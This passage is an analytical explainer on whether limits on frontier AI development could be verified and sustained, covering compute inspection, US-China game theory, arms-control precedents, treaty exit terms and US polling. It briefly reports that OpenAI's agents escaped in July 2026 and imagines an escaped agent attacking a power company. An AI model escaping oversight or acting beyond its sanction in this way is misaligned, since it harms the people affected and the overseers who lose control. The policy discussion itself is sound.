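Early-stage research would probably escape detection. About half the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, according to work by Peter Barnett that Scher cites. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team would eventually have to run a larger experiment, at greater risk of detection, to learn whether its idea mattered.

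Most researchers might stop if frontier AI research became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. This is speculative but sensible, since people with the necessary skills can earn a good living legally and investors avoid projects that could put them in prison. Perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to keep track of. If so, the ban would work mainly because people obeyed it, and inspectors could concentrate on the few who did not, particularly those backed by a government.

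### When AI does the research

Tracking people helps only as long as people do the research, and AI already does part of it. In the spring of 2025, contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool added code that would have taken very high effort on about 2 percent of their working days. A year later the share was about 8 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The figure covers one project and measures programming rather than new ideas, but software is a large part of AI research.

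Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI research could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. In Tadepalli's model, AI can speed up research by taking over more research tasks and by doing more work on each chip. The acceleration sustains itself only if both abilities improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which requires each to score above 1 on the model's scale. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07, barely above the threshold, for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs, the acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of the simulations.

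The result suggests that freezing the number of chips might not be enough to hold AI back. The 49 percent figure is not a treaty's chance of failure, however, because the model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and training, which a treaty would restrict. The largest source of uncertainty in the result is the rate at which algorithms improve, which is poorly measured and also affects how quickly the thresholds erode.

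AI systems that do research would make inspection easier in one way and harder in others. Governments can read every word an AI produces without violating its privacy, at least where no human user is involved. But an AI can be copied in moments, and a secret project that had one would no longer need to recruit scientists who might reveal it. Inspectors would have to examine the content of inference as well as look for training. To be confident, they would need to cover nearly every relevant cluster, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

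Scher and colleagues built their draft around training because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem capable of helping to create superintelligence just by being used. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. If he is right, the draft already needs the more invasive checks that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid, and their claim that it would be sufficient "today" is harder to defend.

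### What could be checked now, later or never

Governments could verify a limit on very large training runs today. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factories, work on site at large data centres and shut down anything they could not understand. Anyone breaking the limit would have to hide roughly 100,000 chips for most of a year to complete a training run of 10^27 operations, and intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding the chips.

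With about a year's work, governments could add better checks on where exported chips are, who is using them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe such checks for existing American controls in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, and suggest that they could later help monitor an international agreement. Chips that report their own activity and resist tampering by a capable government would take longer. Scher and colleagues expect two to five years of development, then a year or two to retrofit chips already in use. Automated review of code and inference would probably take about as long, though nobody has given it a firm date.

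No known method could find every cluster of a few chips, recall a model that people have already downloaded, or prove that nobody is working on a forbidden idea. Governments could tolerate these gaps as long as dangerous AI takes an enormous amount of computing power. But if the compute needed fell tenfold each year, it would fall by a factor of 100 to 100,000 during the two to five years it takes to develop secure chips. A lasting limit would therefore have to slow research well before anyone could reliably verify the slowdown. For those first years, each government would rely mostly on spies, informants and the other side's fear of getting caught.

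## Would rival states join a limit and keep to it?

Fear of getting caught matters only to a government that would otherwise want to cheat. Whether the United States or China would want to depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes: both stop, both race for superintelligence, or one races while the other stops. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows that small differences in belief can change whether a government wants to cheat.

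### Two versions of the race

The scores in this example are invented for illustration. If both countries stop, each scores 0. If only one reaches superintelligence, it gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. If both race, they finish level and again score 0. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 100 points, whoever caused it.

Suppose both governments believe that one country racing has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that two racing, with more corners cut, have an 8 percent chance. Racing alone is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points on average. In each cell, the American score comes first:

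| Risk of 5% (one races) or 8% (both race) | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| **US races** | 4.5, −14.5 | −8, −8 |

The United States scores higher by racing whether China holds back (4.5 against 0) or races (−8 against −14.5). China faces the same choice, so both race and score −8, although both would have scored 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither side can rely on the other's promise to stop unless breaking it carries a penalty.

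Now raise the risk to 20 percent with one country racing and 25 percent with two, and change nothing else:

| Risk of 20% (one races) or 25% (both race) | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| **US races** | −12, −28 | −25, −25 |

Racing alone is now worse than stopping together, so each government would stop if the other did. It would still race against a rival that was racing, because racing then yields −25 and stopping yields −28. This is an assurance game, in which both stopping and both racing are stable outcomes. Which one occurs depends on whether the governments trust each other to stop. With these numbers, a government does better by stopping if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the other will.

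With these values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk reaches about 9 percent. A leader who thought extinction was 100 times as bad as victory was good, instead of 10 times, would refuse to race alone once the risk reached about 1 percent. Two leaders who agree on the risk could therefore be in different games because they weigh extinction differently.

Much of the dispute over bans is about which table is right. Yudkowsky and Soares expect leaders who understand the danger to see their situation as the second table. People who say a rival would carry on are usually describing the first. Trump's remarks suggest a third possibility, which game theorists call deadlock. If AI brings so much growth that both countries racing is better for each than both stopping, neither has a reason to agree to a limit. The first table would become a deadlock if AI's other benefits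 were worth more than about 9 points to each side.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington believed the first table and Beijing the second, Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing, expecting this, would race too, so persuading only one of them is not enough.

Inspections can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. If cheating is discovered early enough for the other side to start racing again, the cheater gets −8 instead of 4.5. The expected payoff from cheating turns negative once the chance of timely discovery passes 36 percent, so verification need not be perfect. But discovering a breach in time may be difficult. In most long-running agreements a government can punish a breach in the next round, while supporters of a ban think there might be no next round after the first successful breach with superintelligence.

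*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that states accepted international nuclear inspections because they believed the risk of nuclear war was high. It notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance at one in three or higher during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union largely escaped the controls they asked others to accept, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the countries leading in AI first.

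### What governments told the Security Council

France convened a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. Sam Altman told the ambassadors that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

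ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Altman asked for international standards, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing them. These requests fall well short of a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models within the previous week.

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were admitting that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Common standards would be less ambitious than the treaty that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked for, but a government could pursue them without first deciding whether superintelligence should exist.

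The United States refused. Michael Kratsios said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". A day earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that America "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. As a permanent member of the Security Council, the United States can veto any binding resolution there.

China, which also has a veto, was less direct. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a technological "clique" and forcing other countries to take sides, and urged governments to promote open-source models. Five days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

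China is friendlier than the United States to international rules in principle, but it has good commercial reasons to promote open models, which would make a limit harder to enforce. Open models spread Chinese technology and weaken the dominance of American companies. In the Council, neither country offered to stop if the other did. Such an offer would show that they were in an assurance game, where each side prefers to stop as long as the other does.

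### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments have made more progress in private, on a narrower subject. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for AI incident alerts. The talks left out American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Hong Kong outlet Now Finance reported that Bessent hoped to develop protocols for runaway AI agents and for attackers who don't work for a state.

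After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it AI and said the exchange would be "in November 2026".

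Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counts an exchange at that month's trade talks as the first dialogue, so the two sides have met at least once. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to compare methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

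Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November or exchanged testing methods. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

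The military promise resembles the ban on blinding lasers more than a ban on superintelligence. Commanders generally want to keep control of their own weapons, so they give up little by making it. It also covers how armed forces use AI rather than how capable the AI may become. Outsiders would struggle to check it, since a missile looks the same whether or not a person approved the launch. It does extend Xi and President Biden's 2024 promise that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

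The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing would badly want to know that Washington had not ordered the attack. But neither government has said publicly what would trigger an alert, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. As of 17 November, they also had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). And a government can't warn of an accident that the company hasn't noticed, as was the case at first with OpenAI's escaped agents.

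Competition continued alongside the diplomacy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen's view that both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects, such as farm exports, and build trust from there.

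Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The talks so far suggest that the two governments can cooperate on accidents, but they provide almost no evidence about whether either would give up a lead.

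### How far apart the two countries are

The size of that lead depends on the measure, and in computing power it is large. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Parrack estimates a smaller gap for the two countries as a whole, a ninefold American advantage.

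Horinger has about seven percent of Colossus 2's capacity. If Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, Epoch AI's figure for the largest known site, then Horinger has the equivalent of about 100,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^27 operations in under ten months.

The gap in models is much smaller. Finke uses an estimate that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". Both could be right about chips while the models stay close, because Chinese developers can learn from published research, imitate American models and rent computing power overseas.

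These two gaps would lead negotiators to favor different limits. The United States would lose more from a cap on the size of training runs, because it could no longer use its extra chips to train larger models. A freeze on the number of chips would hurt China more by making its present shortage permanent. Any agreement would probably have to trade one limit against the other, and American negotiators have so far kept chip controls out of the conversation.

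The country that is behind has a reason to want a joint stop, since it would otherwise probably lose. The leader is tempted to keep going, unless it thinks that winning is itself dangerous. But China may not think it is losing. It could reasonably expect to catch up in chips within a decade, or decide that widespread use of good models matters more than having the best one. And if the United States offered a limit, China might wonder whether the Americans were really frightened or only wanted to preserve their lead.

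### Four earlier limits

Governments and scientists have limited dangerous technologies before, with very different results. Whether cheating was visible, whether people had something else to use and who stood to gain by cheating explain much of the difference:

| Limit | Could others see a breach? | Was there a substitute? | Who gained by cheating? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Rarely; no inspections | Nuclear weapons, for the great powers | A state wanting a secret weapon | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
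| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | Often; inspectors visit declared sites | Conventional weapons | Mainly governments fighting rebels or killing opponents | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (signed 1987) | Yes, by measuring the air | Yes, other chemicals | Manufacturers saving money | Production fell by about 99 percent; scientists caught a large breach |
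| Recombinant DNA moratorium (1974–75) | Partly; scientists publish their work | Other experiments | A scientist wanting to be first | No known breach; safety rules replaced it |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying of these for supporters of an AI ban. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme partly disguised as civilian drug research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Moscow blamed on bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Scher thinks whistleblowers are among the best ways to find secret AI projects, but this one exposed the Soviet programme only 14 years after the treaty took effect.

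Some Soviet scientists later said their colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If so, the Soviet Union broke the treaty partly because, without inspections, it couldn't be sure the Americans were complying, and not only to gain an advantage. The treaty still has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add them, arguing among other things that inspections could expose commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats.

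AI research resembles biology in this respect, because the same laboratory can do legal and illegal work, small teams matter, and a good cover story is easy to find. Large training runs are different because they are much harder to hide. Cheating may also have very different consequences with AI. The Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, so the world could discover the breach late and survive it.

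Large-scale training is more like the chemical industry. Companies make and use many of the regulated chemicals for ordinary purposes, as they do AI chips, and inspectors visit civilian factories without closing them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, which have destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. Most armies gave these weapons up fairly easily because they found them awkward to use and not very effective against protected troops. Giving up superintelligence would be a much greater sacrifice for anyone who expected to control it. A state can also join a treaty and then break it. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American strikes and surrendered the stockpile it had declared, but later used sarin and chlorine.

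The Montreal Protocol, the most often cited success, restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer. A few companies made most CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, came to support a global phase-out as it developed alternatives. The protocol made joining cheaper than refusing by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside and, later, by setting up a fund to help poorer members pay for the change.

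Even so, someone broke the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and within a year they had traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Air measurements had revealed the breach without anyone needing to know which factory was responsible, and there was plenty of time to correct it because ozone loss is gradual. The AI industry is similarly concentrated, and an agreement could use trade in chips to reward members and exclude outsiders. But air monitoring can't detect a hidden training run, and the damage from one might not be gradual.

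Superintelligence also lacks a full substitute. CFCs were easier to replace because a substitute only had to do specific jobs, such as keeping food cold. Narrow AI systems for medicine, driving or weather forecasting could provide some of what people want from superintelligence, but they could not replace a machine expected to do almost everything better than people.

The recombinant DNA moratorium involved no treaty. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they feared the work could create new diseases. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years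 as the feared accidents did not happen.

The AI employees' letter of July 2026 is somewhat similar, since insiders are warning about their own work. But in 1974 the field was small, most of it depended on public grants, and a scientist who paused for a few months risked little more than losing credit for being first. Genentech, the first important company built on the technique, wasn't founded until 1976. The biologists also left the conference with a usable answer, which was to strengthen containment and work with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence. Both sides can cite the episode, since it shows that scientists can stop when asked and that an alarming risk can turn out to be small.

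These cases suggest that a limit on very large training runs is achievable, because the equipment is visible and few companies supply it. They give much less reason to expect that states would obey a ban on research even when they could break it in secret. None of the four agreements required a great power to give up something it believed would bring decisive victory over its rivals. If leaders believe that about superintelligence and think the danger is small, they will be harder to hold to their commitments than any party to these agreements was.

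### How an agreement would end

A government is more likely to join if it knows how it could get out. Finke examined eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most have rules only for a member that wants to leave early. An AI limit also needs conditions for ending, because most of its supporters want development to resume once it is safe.

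Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute and could relax the cap in steps. A good condition for relaxing it would, in Finke's order of priority, measure the danger accurately, leave governments some freedom of action, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. "Researchers have solved the control problem" is close to what people care about but nearly impossible to verify, while "five years have passed" is easy to verify but has nothing to do with safety.

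A fixed term also has the weakness that everyone knows when it ends. Developers could stockpile chips and prepare their next models as the date approached, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press for expiry. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round also removes the threat of future punishment. Letting a council of experts decide when to end the limit avoids a known date, but governments may not accept its judgement. One government might care mainly about rogue AI and another about unemployment, and either might be more willing to take risks than the council.

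A treaty without an exit would not solve this. Under the general law of treaties, members usually can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A government that regretted joining would then have to break the treaty openly or cheat. Finke thinks this would be especially likely with AI, because opinions of its risks and benefits change quickly.

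Finke therefore recommends a combination in which members accept the cap for a fixed period and set up a new organisation at the start. By the end of that period, the organisation would specify the conditions for continuing development safely. Meanwhile, a member could withdraw after giving four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up.

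The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider began to build one, members could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. Most of the 86 international agreements Finke uses for comparison require longer notice, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months. The period works better for a threat from outside than for a dispute between the United States and China. Both already have large data centres, so whichever left first could prepare during the notice period and start a prohibited training run on the day it ended.

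A longer notice period would give the other members more time to negotiate or impose sanctions, but it would make joining less attractive to a government that feared being trapped. Finke's plan postpones the hardest decision, what counts as safe, until after the members have signed. That might be the only way to get signatures, but Washington and Beijing would then have to agree on the answer, perhaps with less goodwill than they had at the start.

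## Is public opposition to AI growing, and why?

The US government's willingness to negotiate a limit on AI will depend partly on American voters, who are much warier of AI than the government is. Large majorities want safety rules and slower development, and about three in ten want companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. But hardly anyone names AI as the country's most important problem. Whether opposition is growing depends on the question asked, the starting year, and the respondents' age and party.

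### What repeated questions show

Since 2021 pollsters at one research organisation have asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results, the latest from 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026:

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
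|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Since then the average has been flat, but concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Some of the fall in the older group may be due to chance, but the figure fell in three surveys in a row.

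Opinion on whether AI is harmful has changed less steadily. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, compared with 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in May 2026. The share has risen sharply since 2025 but not since 2023.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March 2026, found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Over the same period the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, so much of the increase may have come from people making up their minds. A September follow-up with the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the share expecting more harm than good at 53 percent. The margin of error is about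 3 points for each survey and about 4 for the difference between two, so the 11-point rise is real but the 2-point fall may not be.

Anger about AI has also grown. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 30 percent said AI made them angry, up from 19 percent in late 2024.

Unease about AI extends beyond the United States. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports on a survey of 37 countries in which concern was especially widespread in rich countries and had grown in some places but not others.

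### Worry, rules, a pause and a ban

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, 64 percent answered "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center found almost the same share, 63 percent, in a February survey (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

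Regulation is even more popular. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent disagreed. Support is lower when the alternative sounds attractive. When the Rutgers researchers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59 percent chose strict regulation and 25 percent chose minimal regulation.

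Evidence of public support for a pause is more mixed, and some of it comes from campaigners. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which published the Statement on Superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop until their systems' safety could be evaluated. The two results are compatible if many people would accept a pause but prefer a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

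Even the 30 percent chose only a moratorium. None of these questions measures support for a permanent ban on superintelligence like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, so its supporters can't count either the 86 percent or the 30 percent as backing it.

Bans on particular uses already have substantial support. In March, 38 percent of respondents wanted the federal government to ban all AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, while 45 percent preferred a disclosure rule. The Rutgers researchers asked about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. In each case, between 45 and 54 percent thought AI should play no part.

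### How wording moves the answer

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, but by very different margins. Pairs of questions on similar subjects show why a single percentage can mislead:

| Subject | One question | Another question |
|---|---|---|
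| Human survival | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten it (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 33% see a high risk of extinction (Ipsos, October 2026) |
| Harm and good | 55% expect more harm, 34% more good; no middle option (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) | 39% see more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal amounts (Gallup, May 2026) |
| Stopping development | Just under two-thirds support an immediate pause (Future of Life Institute, October 2025) | 30% choose stopping when they could choose slowing down (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) |
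| Who is affected | 57% call AI bad for society (Ipsos, October 2026) | 49% call it bad for them personally (same survey) |

The Ipsos figures come from a survey of 2,545 adults for two news organisations, described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser takes the 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably true, but the result is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is, because someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could sensibly answer "very concerned".

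Adding a middle option to a survey question reduces both positive and negative answers, but it reduces positive answers more. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by less than two to one without a middle option and by more than four to one with it, because mildly optimistic people choose the middle in greater numbers than pessimists do. Campaigners can therefore leave out the middle option to make opposition look larger, or include it to show a higher ratio of negative to positive answers.

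How pollsters recruit people also affects the results. Roser left out surveys of volunteers who sign up online, citing one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When other pollsters put the same question to a random sample, 3 percent agreed. The Rutgers survey used online volunteers, weighted to resemble the population, so the changes it shows over time are probably more reliable than its exact percentages.

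### How much AI matters to voters

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without suggesting answers. Between April and October 2026, no more than 1 percent in any month gave an answer in the category of advances in computers and technology, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table. By comparison, 26 percent named the government and 17 percent named inflation in October.

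The figure probably understates AI's importance a little, because someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment", and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may answer "inflation". Even so, people answer very differently when a pollster raises the subject. In the September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. They could agree with that without weighing AI against their other concerns, as they must when answering an open question.

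This helps to explain why legislators can ignore such large majorities. Voting against popular AI rules may lose a senator few votes, while AI companies will notice a vote in favour. Voters also have no obvious party to turn to. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so a party could use that discontent if it can make people care enough about the issue.

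### The suggested causes

Fear of job losses is the best-supported explanation for growing opposition to AI. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61 to 73 percent, as their general concern also grew. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) found that people who expect job losses are more likely to want AI restricted.

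That link doesn't prove that job fears cause opposition, since people who already dislike AI may expect the worst of it. And among all adults, job pessimism rose 7 points in two years while general concern rose only 1. Most employed Americans are not yet concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, but the share who are rose from 21 percent to 30 percent in the year to March 2026.

Electricity bills explain much of the opposition to data centres. In March, Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65 to 24 percent, and 72 percent of the opponents, or nearly half of all adults, gave electricity costs as a reason. Among opponents, 64 percent cited water use and 41 percent cited noise. The interviewers offered only those three reasons, so respondents could not say that they simply disliked AI. Some opponents may object to a data centre nearby but not to AI itself.

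Worry about harm to children is harder to isolate, because the closest question that pollsters have repeated is about education. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 percent in April 2025 to 64 percent in March 2026. This suggests that concern about schools contributes to the opposition, but the question doesn't mention cheating on homework or emotional dependence on a chatbot, which are very different worries.

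Misbehaving AI agents have had little visible effect on broad measures of public opinion. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was no higher in September 2026 than in March, even though OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape in July. The share who thought AI was moving too fast also hardly changed between February and September, though the two surveys offered slightly different answer options. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll, reports growing concern, so the incidents may have changed how people see AI's gravest risks but not how they expect it to affect their own lives. Asked to choose, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous agents.

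Fear of extinction is common but seldom comes first. When Ipsos asked about five possible dangers, 73 percent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent of many jobs disappearing, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54 percent of greater inequality. Extinction came last, at 33 percent. Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to fear it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent.

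### Party, age and use

Republicans and Democrats have lived through the same three years of AI news, so events alone can't explain why only Democrats became more concerned. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were more concerned about AI by about 15 points, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50 and 51 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later Democrats were more concerned, by 56 to 49 percent.

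One reason seems to be that many people judge AI partly by who is in the White House and which politicians praise it. In the Rutgers figures for late 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, under Trump, confidence had fallen to 44 percent among Democrats and risen to 56 percent among Republicans, while the national average had stayed at 46 percent. If that is right, some of the recent growth in Democratic opposition could reverse under a Democratic president.

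The parties are closer on policy. The same survey found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans favour strict regulation. Yet Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

Young adults used to be the least worried about AI. Now 65 percent of Americans under 30 call it bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over, even though young adults are familiar with it. Using AI doesn't seem to reduce worry much, since 48 percent of daily users are worried about it, close to the national figure of 50 percent. In March, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who felt they knew hardly anything. But people who feel informed are not necessarily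 well informed. Daily users in the Rutgers survey judged only 49 percent of statements about AI correctly, barely better than everyone else.

### Why opposition might grow or fade

People who expect opposition to grow think most of its causes are only beginning. Companies are still building data centres, agents are doing more without supervision, and most workers don't yet fear for their own jobs. If layoffs reached them, their general worry about the economy would become a personal grievance, which is much more likely to decide how they vote. Warnings from inside the industry also add to opposition, although 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. Some may therefore dismiss the warnings as marketing, while others may believe a company that admits its product is dangerous. Young adults will also make up more of the electorate each year, and they are unlikely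 to forget a bad start to their careers.

Opposition could also fade as people get used to AI. The share of Americans who have used a major AI tool rose from 50 percent in late 2024 to 72 percent in summer 2026, and half now say AI is good for them personally. Gallup's measure of perceived harm fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025, so opinion can soften while the technology spreads. In a May 2026 poll, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their view of AI had become more positive over the past year (The Washington Times, 2026).

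The economist Anthony Downs gave a more general reason in 1972, when he described a cycle of public attention to social problems. An alarming event makes people notice a problem that experts already knew about, and the public demands a solution. Then people learn what it would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines and attention moves to another problem, often before anyone has solved the first. Downs thought this was most likely when most people do not suffer from the problem, many benefit from its cause, and it no longer makes exciting news.

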